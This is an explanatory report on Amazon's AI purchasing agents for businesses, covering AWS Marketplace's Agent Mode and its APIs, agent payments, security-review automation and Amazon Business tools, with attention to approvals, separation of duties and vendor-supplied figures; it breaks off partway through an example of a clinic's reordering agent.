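# Amazon's AI agents for business purchasing: what they buy, who approves it, and whether companies will adopt them before consumers

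## How companies buy, and what Amazon announced in November 2026

In November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began letting companies give AI agents a budget and rules for buying software on AWS Marketplace, its online store for other companies' software, data and services. An AI agent is software that uses a language model and other programs to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no direction between steps. According to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), a company can decide in advance which purchases its agents can make on their own and which a person must approve. Amazon has also been adding AI tools to Amazon Business, its separate store where organisations buy physical goods such as office and cleaning supplies.

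### The steps of an ordinary purchase

Procurement is the process an organisation follows to buy something, from stating a need to paying the invoice. Shao's article gives the example of a company that is building a website and needs a login page. Many companies subscribe to a sign-in service from an outside vendor such as Okta instead of writing their own software.

The person doing the work, here a product manager, identifies the need. The manager, or more likely an engineer on the team, searches for vendors and compares a few on features, price and licence terms. For a large contract, a procurement officer then takes over and sends out a request for proposals, which invites vendors to bid.

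Security staff outside the team then check how the vendor would handle the company's data. They usually ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an outside auditor's assessment of the vendor's security controls, and send a questionnaire. Adam Markowitz, who runs Drata, which sells software for these checks, told Shao that a single review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that doing it by hand has meant weeks of emails and spreadsheets. Meanwhile, lawyers review the contract's terms on liability, renewal and termination. The budget holder, often the head of the department paying for the purchase, approves the spending, and above a certain amount a finance controller must approve it too.

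Procurement or finance staff next issue a purchase order, a numbered document that authorises the purchase. According to AWS's technical documentation page *Agreement APIs*, organisations require purchase orders so that staff buy from approved suppliers and all spending is budgeted, approved and assigned to a cost centre. The next step is delivery. For the sign-in service, an engineer activates the subscription and connects it to the website; for a pallet of printer paper, someone at the loading dock signs for it. Finally, accounts payable clerks compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before they pay.

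Much of the waiting happens midway through a purchase, during the security review. In *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* (Haranas, 2026), AWS vice president Julia Chen says this review typically takes eight to ten weeks. In a June 2026 survey by the software review site G2, which Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. Chen and Markowitz both have a faster review to sell, so their figures call for some caution. G2 has less at stake, though most buyers in its survey gave a different answer. Still, an agent that finds the right product in minutes saves a company little time if the security review then takes two months.

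Companies don't let the product manager simply buy the service, partly because the product manager and the budget holder know different things. The product manager knows what the website needs but not what else the department has committed to, and has good reason to want the purchase. The budget holder is responsible for the money but often can't tell one sign-in service from another. The other reason is to prevent fraud. An employee who could choose a supplier, approve the spending and confirm the delivery could pay a friend's company for something it never delivered, so auditors expect companies to divide these powers among several people, which is called separation of duties.

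AWS Marketplace has been a poor fit for this arrangement. Most of the people who approve software purchases (Chen lists finance controllers, procurement officers, budget holders and legal reviewers) have no AWS account. They have had to wait for the IT department to give them access or let the technical team approve purchases for them. Letting the technical team approve is quicker, but it means the side that asked for the purchase also approves it.

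An agent that shops for the product manager also acts for the requester. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president responsible for Marketplace, sees no need for separate approval of a free trial or a month of pay-as-you-go service for building a prototype. "You shouldn't have to approve that," he told Shao. Pre-authorisation gives an agent permission in advance to make a defined kind of purchase without asking each time. The budget holder still decides, but judges the whole class of purchases once, before anyone knows which vendor the agent will pick, and so gives up the chance to object to a particular purchase.

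### AWS Marketplace and Amazon Business

The two stores have little in common beyond their owner. What a company buys on AWS Marketplace is usually a continuing agreement: a subscription, a licence or a contract for services, with terms for a lawyer to read and a vendor that may hold the company's data. The charge normally appears on the customer's AWS bill, beside the charges for computing and storage. Omdia's *Hyperscaler marketplaces are exploding as a procurement platform for enterprise customers* (2026) reports that customers like the single bill. A stronger attraction is that a share of what they buy on the marketplace counts towards the minimum spending that many large customers have promised their cloud provider in return for discounts. The finance department has then approved the spending in general before anyone has chosen a product, which makes budget approval easier for both people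 and agents.

AWS tends to describe the store's size in customers and listings. AWS (2025) counted over 30,000 listings when it introduced its shopping assistant in late 2025. At about the same time, Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode* reported more than 3 million subscriptions. Ruba Borno, another AWS vice president, spoke of "hundreds of thousands of customers" to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move*, and said that 13 sellers had each sold over $1 billion there. Watson (2025), in *Snowflake hits USD $2 billion in AWS Marketplace sales*, reported that the data company Snowflake, one of the largest sellers, passed $2 billion in sales through the store in 2025 alone. AI products are a growing part of the stock. According to Albertson (2026), in *Software growth*, AWS expected about 50 partners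 when it opened a section for AI agents and tools in July 2025, but 900 joined at the launch, and the section had more than 3,400 listings a year later.

Estimates of total sales come from research firms, which count several cloud providers together and disagree widely. Omdia's *Hyperscaler Cloud Marketplace Sales to Hit $163 Billion by 2030* puts sales on the AWS, Microsoft and Google marketplaces at $30 billion in 2024. It forecasts growth of 29.1% a year from 2025 to 2030, which implies roughly $45 billion for 2025. Futurum Group also includes Oracle, but its 2025 estimate is less than half that, at a little over $21 billion, or about 5% of the world's spending on enterprise software. The two firms presumably count different things. Snowflake's sales on AWS alone would be almost a tenth of Futurum's total, which is possible but suggests the true total may be higher.

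Amazon Business is easier to measure because Amazon publishes a sales figure for it. It opened in the United States in 2015 and now operates in 11 countries, selling products from laboratory beakers to bananas for the break room. Amazon reported more than 11 million customer organisations, including 97 of the 100 largest American companies on the Fortune list, and $60 billion of annualised gross sales for the second quarter of 2026. The sales figure is the quarter's total scaled up to a full year. It includes goods that other merchants sell through the site, so it is considerably larger than Amazon's own revenue from the business. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Business Reaches $60 Billion* compares it with $35 billion in 2023 and $25 billion in 2021, and estimates that it is about 7% of everything that Amazon and its merchants sell.

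Even on Omdia's larger estimate, Amazon Business turns over more money than AWS Marketplace. Its $60 billion divided among 11 million organisations is only about $5,500 a year each. A hospital chain will spend many times that, but the typical order is for something that doesn't need a security review. Buyers can return a wrong box of gloves much more easily than they can undo a year's contract for software that already holds customer records.

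### Four degrees of delegation

News reports use "buys" or "shops" for several quite different things an agent can do, including recommending a product, preparing an order, committing to it and paying for it.

When an agent recommends, it names products that suit a need and may compare them. The company owes nothing and can ignore the advice. Agent Mode, the conversational service that AWS added to Marketplace in November 2025, did this from the start. A buyer describes a project, and the service returns a side-by-side comparison of suitable products.

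Preparing an order means assembling what a purchase requires without accepting the purchase. From the beginning, Agent Mode could also draft a purchasing proposal for the buyer to download and send to colleagues for approval. Walmart's consumer agent, Sparky, does something similar when it turns a handwritten holiday list into a full shopping cart that the shopper has not yet bought.

AWS's technical documentation distinguishes preparing a purchase from committing to it, which binds the company. AWS's guide to access control lists separate permissions for creating an agreement request and accepting it through the Agreements API, which lets one program buy from Marketplace on another's instructions. Accepting the request makes the purchase, according to AWS's *Logging Agreement API calls with CloudTrail*. A company can therefore let an agent draw up the subscription to the sign-in service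 and reserve the acceptance for an employee. If it grants the agent both permissions, the agent can start the subscription itself.

Paying means transferring money or a claim on it. For example, an agent gathering data might come across a web service that charges for each request. AgentCore payments, a component of AWS's platform for running agents, lets the agent pay in a stablecoin (a digital token whose value follows an ordinary currency) and continue its work, up to a spending limit for the session. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes this arrangement, which relies on x402, an open protocol for requesting and making a payment within a single exchange between programs.

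A company may ordinarily commit to a purchase weeks before paying for it. When an agent accepts a Marketplace subscription, it commits its company, and the finance department pays the AWS bill later. The agent can therefore commit the company to a lot of spending without making any payments itself. In the x402 case, the agent commits and pays at the same time, so there is no invoice for a clerk to question.

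These distinctions help explain some of November's news. Chen told Haranas that the new checkout in Agent Mode "actually allows agents to buy", just after describing it as a conversation that ends "with a human confirmation", meaning that a person explicitly accepts that particular purchase. The agent therefore prepares the order and the person commits to it. Yanchyshyn, by contrast, told Shao that companies may let agents buy certain categories of product "100% independently", in which case the agent commits. A company can also give the same agent different authority for different purchases. For example, it might let the agent start a free trial but only prepare a three-year contract.

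### Timeline

- 30 November 2025: AWS introduces Agent Mode, which recommends software and drafts purchasing proposals.
- 6 May 2026: AWS (2026) releases the Agreements API, through which software can accept offers and update purchase orders.
- 7 May 2026: AWS opens a preview of AgentCore payments, built with the payment companies Coinbase and Stripe.
- 18 August 2026: AgentCore payments leaves preview, with AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).
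- 27 October 2026: Amazon Business adds a tool that measures savings and updates its Assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Business Debuts New Procurement Tools* (2026).
- 10 November 2026: PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Bring AI Agents Closer to the Purchase* (2026) covers Amazon's push for agents that buy supplies within company spending rules.
- 19 November 2026: Shao reports in Fortune on budgets, rules and pre-authorisation for agents on AWS Marketplace.
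- 30 November 2026: At its re:Invent conference AWS launches agent purchases through x402 on the customer's AWS bill, checkout in Agent Mode, and card purchases without an AWS account.

Software could thus commit a company to a purchase on AWS Marketplace as early as May, if the company built the program and gave it permission. Much of what Amazon added in November is for the people who approve purchases. Companies can now set an agent's budget and decide which purchases a person must see. Haranas reports that they can write these policies without first opening an AWS account, which addresses the earlier problem of finance controllers not having access.

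Neither Shao nor Haranas says how many purchases agents have completed. On 4 December Albertson quoted Yanchyshyn as saying that customers use agents for research and that "we're getting pretty close" to agents making purchases. The interview is part of a series that the news site SiliconANGLE produces with AWS, and Yanchyshyn may have given it before the November launches. But he had good reason to mention agents that were already making purchases, if there were any, and he described such purchases as still to come.

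## What agents do when a company buys software on AWS Marketplace

Yanchyshyn's remark that agents were "getting pretty close" to making purchases was published in December, but Albertson (2026) had already quoted it in July in *Enterprise agents drive AI growth in AWS Marketplace*. That was four months before AWS added a checkout to Agent Mode, so the remark doesn't show whether agents have bought anything since.

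Until November, AWS Marketplace's Agent Mode mainly found and compared products. It now also has a checkout function, a compliance function that shortens the security review, and a deployment function that installs the product, according to *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026). A company can also write its own program, with or without a language model, to search the store and buy from it through AWS's application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of commands that one program can send to another.

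### From a short request to a comparison

Buyers used to search the store with keywords such as "database". Yanchyshyn told Shao that they now describe what they want to build and what the software must do, and an agent expands this into a long list of requirements. Agent Mode asks the buyer questions along the way. If the company already has written requirements, the buyer can upload the document.

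For a login page, the list might cover how many people will sign in, whether they can use a Google account, and which country their data must be stored in. Language models are good at making such lists because many companies have needed a login page and written about it. The agent may well list something the product manager would have forgotten. But it can't account for a sign-in service with spare capacity that another department already pays for, unless someone tells it about the service or gives it access to the company's contracts.

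Procurement in large companies is slow and heavy with documents, as Yanchyshyn complained to George, managing editor of the technology site CIOL. But some of the delay comes from departments finding out what the others need. A product manager who gets a list that looks complete in a minute has less reason to ask the legal team what it would add.

AWS says Agent Mode bases its recommendations on AWS's own data, security and compliance records, verified information about vendors, and current web pages. It can recommend software, data, consulting services, or a package that combines products from several sellers. It also produces a comparison table that changes as the buyer refines the request. Yanchyshyn argues that a seller can't anticipate every buyer's question when writing a listing, so it makes more sense to build the comparison when the buyer asks. An agent working on another task can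 also consult the service through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools.

Much of the information Agent Mode uses comes from companies with something to sell. Vendors write the listings, and since November AWS's partners (the consultancies and software firms that sell alongside it) have been able to add "perspectives" on how a product suits a particular industry. AWS backs these with customer case studies and the partners' certified specialities. In June AWS gave sellers an AI tool that drafts their listings from existing material. Yanchyshyn, whom Albertson quotes, said sellers want listings that rank well in searches and that "buyers are not just human anymore". One language model may therefore write the description that another uses to recommend a product, and a trial of the product is a better guide than either the description or the recommendation.

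Many buyers already use AI for this part of the work. *AI Is Reshaping How B2B Software Deals Are Won and Lost* (2026), a July summary of a survey by the review site G2, reported that 82% of respondents had taken software recommendations from an AI chatbot in the previous two years. For the full report, the *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026), G2 questioned 1,038 people in June who make or influence purchases for their companies, across North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. G2 describes it as an online survey and doesn't explain how it found the respondents.

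Buyers who had used a chatbot for recommendations were also more likely to stay with their first shortlist. Among them, 80% had bought from that list in at least three of their last five purchases, compared with 65% of the other buyers. G2 concludes that products missing from a chatbot's answer lose sales early. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because people who decide quickly are more likely to use chatbots. These figures are for AI chatbots in general, and Agent Mode may have more or less influence.

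### Price and licence

Once a buyer has a product in mind, the checkout assistant answers questions about how the vendor charges for it, what the licence allows and whether the company may need a purchase order.

These questions can be harder to answer than they seem. A sign-in service might charge for each person who logs in during a month, sell blocks of users a year in advance, or do both. One product on AWS Marketplace may also have several offers. According to AWS's *GetOfferTerms*, an offer can include a free trial, a payment schedule, and terms on support and renewal.

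AI has made software prices less predictable too. In G2's survey, 49% of buyers said a current vendor had offered them a price that varies with use or results instead of a fixed subscription. The same share said their chief financial officer had reversed a purchase in the past year after the buying team approved it. A price explanation that the finance department can follow is therefore useful. AWS had already added a tool in August that explains complicated pricing, which could help technology chiefs defend AI purchases to finance chiefs and boards, according to *AWS targets AI cost concerns with new Marketplace Insights tool* (Ghoshal, 2026).

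A program may also generate the price. In late 2025 AWS introduced express private offers. The seller sets pricing rules in advance, and AWS uses them to send a qualifying customer a personalised price within minutes. The customer can get a discount without a sales call, but only up to the limit the seller's rules allow. Yanchyshyn told George that large companies will still negotiate complex purchases through the ordinary sales process.

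A company that accepts an offer accepts the seller's legal terms as written, regardless of how the assistant summarized them. This matters little for a month's use of a cheap tool, because few companies would pay a lawyer to read the terms anyway. For a three-year contract, a lawyer can use the assistant's summary to decide where to look first.

### Security review

The questionnaire for a security review might ask whether the vendor encrypts stored data, which of its employees can see it and how soon the vendor would report a breach. Markowitz, the head of Drata, told Shao that a questionnaire of 100 lines might contain only the 50 or 60 requirements he mentioned. The vendor answers the questions and sends supporting documents. Reviewers give particular weight to the SOC 2 report because an outside auditor wrote it. The reviewer then looks for evidence on each requirement and emails the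 vendor about whatever is missing.

The list of questions keeps growing because most vendors now use AI and buyers want to know how. Drata analysed 2.1 million security questions that passed through its platform over nine months and found that questions about AI had risen by more than 30% (Lagonsin, 2026, *Drata launches AI agent governance for enterprises*).

Drata's agent takes over the searching and much of the correspondence. It collects the vendor's documents, checks them against set criteria, assigns risk scores and sends follow-up questionnaires about any gaps, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Drata Launches AI Agent for Vendor Risk Management*. For each requirement, it quotes the passage that supports its conclusion. For a requirement that the vendor encrypt stored customer data, for example, it might quote the auditor's description of the encryption test in the SOC 2 report. The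 reviewer can check that passage in seconds, whereas finding it might have taken an hour. Markowitz says the agent takes the whole process "down to minutes".

The quoted passage helps guard against language models' well-known tendency to make things up, because the reviewer can see whether the sentence is in the report and means what the agent took it to mean. It offers less protection against omissions. For example, the auditor may describe the encryption on page 12 and note on page 70 that it failed a test in March. A reviewer who checks only an accurate quotation from page 12 won't learn of the failure. Catching it would require reading the whole report, which is the work the agent is meant to save. Markowitz didn't give Shao an error rate, but a company could do a full review by hand for a few vendors to see how often the agent had missed something.

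The agent also needs access to the documents. Many vendors keep them in what Drata and its competitor Vanta call a Trust Center, a web page where buyers can find certificates, audit reports and descriptions of security controls. In June 2025, Drata (2025) announced a trial with AWS that put vendors' Trust Centers into their AWS Marketplace listings. A year later, Padval (2026) reported in *The Vanta Trust Center is now on AWS Marketplace* that listings included more than 300 Trust Centers from Vanta's customers. Yanchyshyn has put the number of sellers in the store at more than 6,000, so about one in twenty has a Vanta Trust Center in its listings. If a vendor has no Trust Center, a person or an agent still has to write to the vendor and ask for the documents.

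Chen's eight to ten weeks is how long one review typically takes now from start to finish, and she gave Haranas no figure for reviews that use the new compliance function. Padval, writing for Vanta, says that security teams spend an average of nine working weeks a year on all their vendor reviews combined. If Padval's figure is roughly right, a team that reviews ten vendors a year works less than five days on each.

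The rest of the eight to ten weeks must be mostly waiting, perhaps for the vendor to reply, for lawyers to agree on confidentiality, or for the reviewer to finish other work. A Trust Center should cut the wait for the vendor. An agent that reads faster saves some of the five days, and also shortens the queue if reading causes it.

G2's survey supports the view that the security review is a common obstacle, though it doesn't show how long one takes. Overall, 39% of buyers named the review as the biggest delay, compared with 32% for budget approval and 25% for planning the installation. In companies with at least 1,000 employees, which G2 classes as enterprises, 50% named the review. Finance may be catching up as an obstacle. The share of buyers who said finance staff took part in software decisions rose from 31% to 46% in a year, while the share for information security staff fell from 32%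 to 25%. A security review that takes minutes won't bring the software much sooner if the company is still waiting for its finance chief.

A buyer who reads a vendor's documents perfectly still learns only what the vendor and its auditor put in them. A SOC 2 report covers particular systems on one date or over a past period, so it may not cover the product the company wants to buy, and it can't show later changes, such as the vendor moving its data to another supplier or dismissing half its security staff. Questionnaire answers are the vendor's own account. Neither will reveal a flaw that nobody has found, or a break-in that the vendor hasn't noticed or doesn't want to disclose. Vanta advertises Trust Centers to vendors as a way to close deals faster, so vendors have good reason to present themselves favorably there. A sound product can also still be unsafe if the buyer sets it up badly.

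Human reviewers who rely on the same documents miss the same things, so this isn't a reason to go back to email. A company that wants to know more could question the vendor's other customers or hire specialists to try to break into the product. If an agent checks the documents in minutes, the security staff should have more time for these extra checks.

### How a program completes a purchase

Agent Mode's checkout ends with a person's confirmation, but a company's own program can buy without one. It needs the Discovery API, which AWS (2026) launched in April and which gives programs access to the store's products and prices, and the Agreements API, which followed in May and makes the purchase. The program first searches for a suitable product. It then sends these five commands:

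| Command | What AWS returns | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| ListPurchaseOptions | The offers available for the product | None |
| GetOffer | The offer's pricing model, and an identifier needed to request a quote | None |
| GetOfferTerms | The price, legal, payment, support and renewal terms | None |
| CreateAgreementRequest | A quote with its own identifier, the expected charges and, on request, estimated taxes | Prepares the order |
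| AcceptAgreementRequest | The identifier of the new agreement | Commits the company |

AWS's catalogue separates products from offers. A product is the software itself, and an offer is one set of prices and terms on which a company can buy it. ListPurchaseOptions, GetOffer and GetOfferTerms only look up this information, so a program can call them repeatedly without buying anything.

With CreateAgreementRequest, the program states which terms it wants and fills in the choices they leave open, such as the number of users, the length of the contract and whether it renews automatically. In the example in AWS's *CreateAgreementRequest*, a program requests a one-year contract for five administrators and ten read-only users. The quote lists $100 due on acceptance and a second charge, due in the billing period, with no amount, presumably because the amount depends on use. An agent with a budget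 of $150 couldn't tell from this quote whether the purchase would stay within it.

The program must accept the quote before it expires. It does so with the AcceptAgreementRequest command, which creates the agreement and binds the buyer, according to AWS's *Work with the Agreement API as a buyer*. The program sends the quote's identifier and can add purchase order numbers. If the company's administrator has made purchase orders required, AWS returns an error when the number is missing. AWS's *AcceptAgreementRequest* lists no other inputs, so there is no field for the name of a person who approved the purchase.

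AWS has published a sample purchasing portal that sends the command only "after user confirmation". The confirmation step is in the portal's own code, so another programmer could leave it out and AWS would still create the same agreement.

The company can cancel a mistaken pay-as-you-go purchase with one more command, but it has to ask the seller to cancel any other type of agreement, including an annual contract. It can add users to an existing agreement, but AWS doesn't allow changes that would lead to a refund. If an agent requests a quote for 500 users instead of 50, the company can let the quote expire. Once the agent has accepted the quote, the company can reduce the order only if the seller agrees.

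Some settings, such as automatic renewal, keep costing money after the purchase. For services whose price varies, such as consulting, the buyer must also choose how to handle the seller's later requests for payment. The company can approve each request itself or have requests approved automatically if nobody responds within a set time, which is ten days in AWS's example. If an agent chooses automatic approval to reduce delays, the company loses its chance to question later requests unless somebody is watching for them.

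Few of the buyers G2 surveyed want to let an agent make the final decision. Nearly half (47%) would let an agent do research and make recommendations while people make all final decisions, and another 21% would limit it to research. Only 9% were comfortable with an agent making purchases within approved limits, and 2% would let it buy without prior approval.

But buyers were more willing when G2 asked which tasks they would let an agent handle. 31% chose purchases from vendors the company has already approved, 29% chose extra usage and add-ons, and 28% chose routine renewals. Buyers seem to object more to purchasing agents in general than to an agent buying ten more seats of something they already use. The 9% may therefore understate what companies would allow for a specific purchase.

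### Installing the product

After the purchase, the company has a right to use the product, but the product may not be working yet. The program checks whether AWS has granted or refused access. For online software, it also fetches a code that the company must use within 30 minutes to set up its account with the vendor.

AWS had been trying to shorten this stage before November. It offered a quick-launch feature for online software and guided installation for products from Databricks and CrowdStrike. It also let customers give a vendor temporary permission to set up its product in their AWS account. Agent Mode's deployment function is more ambitious. According to Chen, it writes a plan for each buyer and carries it out in the buyer's AWS environment. Shao says it works for "supported software" but doesn't say how much of the store that includes.

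AWS has a commercial reason to care about installation because, Yanchyshyn told George, customers who get going quickly are more likely to renew. He also said, citing research he didn't name, that a quarter of the online applications companies buy are rarely used. An agent could help with those only if they are unused because nobody had time to set them up, rather than because nobody wanted them.

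Installation also requires more trust than buying. A budget limits the damage an agent can do when it buys a product, but to install one, the agent needs authority to change the company's systems. An agent that connects a sign-in service incorrectly could lock customers out of a live website or let strangers in, even if the service cost nothing. A company might reasonably let an agent buy such a service by itself but have an engineer connect it to the live site.

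### The sign-in service from start to finish

In Shao's example, an AI agent builds the website and chooses the sign-in service on its own. The article covers the purchase in a few sentences, but AWS's documentation can fill in the steps.

1. Recommending: the agent lists what the login page needs, consults Agent Mode and picks a suitable service. The company owes nothing.
2. Preparing: the agent looks up the vendor's offers, selects one with a free trial and requests a quote. The company still owes nothing.
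3. Committing: the agent accepts the quote. The trial is free, but the company has now agreed to the vendor's legal terms. It has also used up its free trial, since AWS allows only one for each product.
4. Installing: the agent sets up an account with the vendor, connects the service to a prototype of the website and tests it. This step involves no new purchase.
5. Committing again: if the prototype needs more time, the agent starts a month of pay-as-you-go service. The company now owes money for whatever it uses.
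6. Paying: AWS adds the charge to the company's bill, and the finance department pays it.

Shao writes that the agent might "pay for a month", though strictly it only commits the company to paying. According to Haranas, if the agent also bought data on AWS Marketplace through x402 while building the site, the charge would go on the same AWS bill.

In this example the agent acts on its own recommendation, so the last human decision came earlier, when the company agreed to let agents start trials. Yanchyshyn defends this by saying that the product manager may not know which sign-in service to choose anyway. He has a point, since the manager's approval would then be a formality. A month of pay-as-you-go service is also about the easiest software purchase to reverse, because the company can cancel it without asking the vendor.

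A low-cost trial can effectively decide which vendor wins a much larger contract. Once the agent has built the login page around one vendor's service, switching to another means rewriting part of the site and perhaps moving every user's account. By the time an annual contract reaches the procurement officer, that vendor already has a working product in place, while its competitors have only a listing. A company can reduce this advantage by having the agent build the prototype with two vendors' services, which is a small job for an agent but would once have taken an engineer an extra week.

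The security review can wait while the prototype has only made-up users, because the vendor holds no customer data yet. Before real customers sign up, the security staff will want to see the vendor's SOC 2 report.

### AWS's figures for time saved

Chen told Haranas that buyers who use AWS Marketplace report "70 percent faster discovery and 60 percent procurement time savings". She named no study and didn't say how many buyers reported this or what they were comparing it with. Her wording suggests that the buyers estimated the savings themselves and that AWS, or someone working for it, collected the answers. The figures describe AWS Marketplace as a whole and can hardly measure what Agent Mode's checkout, compliance and deployment functions save, because AWS launched those functions the same week.

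Without a baseline, "70% faster" discovery could mean that it takes 70% less time or that it runs at 1.7 times the former speed, which saves only about 41%. The buyers may have been comparing AWS Marketplace with buying directly from vendors or with their own purchases some years earlier, possibly from memory. Satisfied customers are probably also more willing to answer AWS's questions.

The 60% is hard to reconcile with Chen's figure for security reviews. If a purchase takes fourteen weeks, including two to find a product and nine for the security review, a 60% saving would leave less than six weeks for everything, which isn't enough for the review alone. Perhaps the 60% leaves out the security review, or counts staff hours instead of calendar weeks. Either would still be a real saving, but the engineer waiting for the software would see little of it. The 70% is easier to believe but matters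 less, because finding the product in 70% less time would save about ten days out of the fourteen weeks.

AWS had already published this kind of figure in late 2025, when it wrote that customers who install products through the store get to market 30% faster than with "traditional go-to-market methods". It didn't explain what those methods were or how it had measured the difference.

A customer can get better evidence from its own records. Most companies know when someone asked for a product, when they issued the purchase order and when an employee first logged in, so they can compare how long purchases took before and after they began using Agent Mode. They would need to compare similar purchases, because a free trial that an agent starts in minutes will always look faster than a three-year contract signed the year before.

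## What agents do when a company buys goods on Amazon Business

The ready-made AI tools Amazon has described for Amazon Business mostly give advice. A company that wants software to place its orders must write the program itself or connect one from another supplier.

News coverage suggested that Amazon was further along. On 10 November, PYMNTS wrote that Amazon wants businesses to use agents for "buying supplies and managing purchases within company spending rules". The sentence names no Amazon product, but the word "supplies" suggests Amazon Business, and Shao's report on agents with budgets at AWS Marketplace did not come out until nine days later.

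Amazon had been promoting the idea for some weeks. *The Reshape 2026 agenda is live* (Calvert, 2026) lists sessions at its customer conference in Nashville on 27 and 28 October about "agentic B2B procurement", AI-powered purchase controls, and the steps from AI-driven discovery to the purchase order. But the developer announcements in Amazon Business' *New: Invoices API is now live* (2026), which run to October, include no buying agent, so PYMNTS was most likely describing an ambition. Amy Worth, who runs Amazon Business in the UK, told TechRadar (2026) more modestly that AI "removes friction and administration rather than replacing expertise".

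### Amazon Business Assistant

Amazon introduced the Assistant as a beta in November 2025 to explain the store's business features. *Say hello to Amazon Business Assistant* (Hawthorne, 2025) gives sample questions, such as how to set up approval workflows and whether a company can block single items instead of a whole category. In May 2026, Amazon extended the Assistant to questions about the customer's own account (Amazon Business, 2026). A buyer can now ask where an order is, who is reviewing it and which approvals are waiting. Members of Amazon's paid programme for businesses can also ask which users have unusual spending.

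The Assistant answers general questions from Amazon's help pages and feature descriptions. To suggest savings, it typically starts from the average price the company paid for an item over the past 12 months. Amazon Business warns that the Assistant has little information about custom prices, meaning those a customer has negotiated. Large organisations are the most likely to have such prices, so they have the most reason to check the Assistant's advice.

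In September, the Assistant was available only to American customers on desktop computers, and only on certain account settings pages. Amazon had not by then described any way for it to place, repeat or change an order. If a buyer asks how to set up recurring deliveries, the Assistant explains the steps and the buyer carries them out. Unless the 27 October update added an ordering function, the Assistant only gives advice, which makes it closer to a help desk than to an AI agent.

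Amazon sends business customers who have questions about products to Alexa for Shopping, its consumer shopping assistant. They can ask it to find the best ergonomic chair under $300 or to compare several laptops for video calls. Amazon says in its consumer announcement that the assistant can also buy an item once its price reaches a target. Amazon's description for business customers covers only research and comparison, so the buying function may not work on business accounts.

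### Value Intelligence and the baseline for savings

Value Intelligence, which Amazon launched on the same day as the Assistant's update, is a reporting tool and doesn't choose or order anything. It shows figures for cost savings, efficiency and compliance with purchasing policy "in a single, complete view", according to an Amazon news release that PYMNTS quoted.

A savings figure depends on the baseline, and Amazon already used more than one before October. The Assistant compares prices with what the company itself paid over the past year. Amazon's savings dashboard starts from the price on the product page. It also counts a saving when the business price is below a reference price, which Amazon Business defines as the median that customers paid for the product on Amazon over 90 days, excluding limited-time promotions. Value Intelligence may well use the dashboard's method. Amazon Business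 acknowledges in its advice to procurement teams that finance departments usually prefer to start from past spending and adjust it for volume, the mix of goods and market conditions.

Suppose a clinic paid $20 for a box of gloves last year. The product page now shows $26, and a quantity discount lowers the clinic's price to $23. The dashboard would report a saving of $3 a box, although the clinic is paying $3 more than last year. If glove prices have risen 30% everywhere, the finance department's adjusted baseline is also $26, which gives the same $3 saving. If they have risen only 10%, the baseline is $22 and the clinic has overpaid by $1 a box.

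The 90-day median is useful because it is based on prices customers paid, whereas a seller can invent a list price. But the median covers only Amazon, so a buyer can't use it to tell whether a local wholesaler was cheaper.

Efficiency is harder to measure than compliance, because any figure has to assume how long the purchase would have taken otherwise. Compliance can be measured by comparing purchases with company policy, although a company with a loose policy will score well. Dashboards that Amazon introduced in Spain in July already make this comparison, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Business Brings AI Spend Visibility Tools to Spanish Procurement Teams* (2026).

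A related tool, Savings Insights, recommends ways to save. It examines 12 months of purchases and ranks possible savings by value, according to Amazon Business' *Get actionable, AI-powered recommendations with Savings Insights* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that it might suggest a quantity discount or Subscribe & Save, Amazon's discount for recurring deliveries. Both also bring Amazon more business, and the clinic may save nothing by buying 40 boxes at a discount if it throws ten away.

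### Orders placed by a program

Programs can place orders on Amazon Business through its Ordering API. The current version of the API is dated October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The program that uses it can be an AI agent or a simple script that counts boxes.

Since March 2026, a program has been able to handle the whole purchase with three APIs, according to Amazon Business' *Release Notes 2026* (2026). It finds a product with the Product Search API, fills a cart and estimates the total cost with the Cart API, and places the order with the Ordering API. The order must include the items, a shipping address, a payment method and the expected price, according to Amazon Business' *Ordering API overview*.

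The expected price matters only if the company has turned on order safeguards. Amazon then fills the order if the item price, subtotal and total are no higher than expected. It rejects the order if the price exceeds both the expected amount and a tolerance the company has set, according to Amazon Business' *Using order safeguards*. Without safeguards, Amazon charges the price of the featured offer, the default on the product page. Amazon Business' *Placing an order* recommends safeguards against sharp price rises, longer delivery times and low stock.

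On Amazon Business, a program can submit an order and specify the payment method in a single command, whereas on AWS Marketplace it first receives a quote and then accepts it with a second command. A company that wants an employee to review the order first can have the program stop at the cart. The Cart API synchronises the cart with Amazon's website, so the employee can check out there.

Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), so a company's own agent will probably have to use these APIs. Many companies won't need to write the program themselves. Calvert counts more than 300 outside systems that connect to Amazon Business, including the procurement software that large organisations already use. Amazon Business also has a server for the Model Context Protocol, the standard through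 which other agents can consult Agent Mode on AWS Marketplace, but this server only lets a programmer's AI assistant search and read Amazon Business technical documentation, not buy goods.

| Function | What it does | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Business Assistant | Answers account questions and suggests savings | Recommending |
| Savings Insights | Suggests cheaper ways to buy the usual items | Recommending |
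| Alexa for Shopping, as offered to businesses | Researches and compares products | Recommending |
| Value Intelligence | Reports savings, efficiency and compliance | None |
| Spend Anomaly Monitoring | Flags unusual transactions | None |
| Cart API | Fills a cart and estimates the total cost | Preparing |
| Ordering API | Places the order with a stated payment method | Committing and arranging payment |
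| Subscribe & Save | Repeats a delivery on a schedule | Committing, on a person's standing instruction |

Subscribe & Save is a simple kind of pre-authorisation that needs no AI. A person chooses the product and the schedule once, and the deliveries continue, which works well until the product is out of stock.

### Reordering cleaning supplies

A county health clinic that uses ten tubs of disinfectant wipes a week might connect an AI agent to the Ordering API. The agent orders 40 tubs at $9 each whenever the clinic has only two weeks' supply left. One Monday, the usual seller is out of stock.

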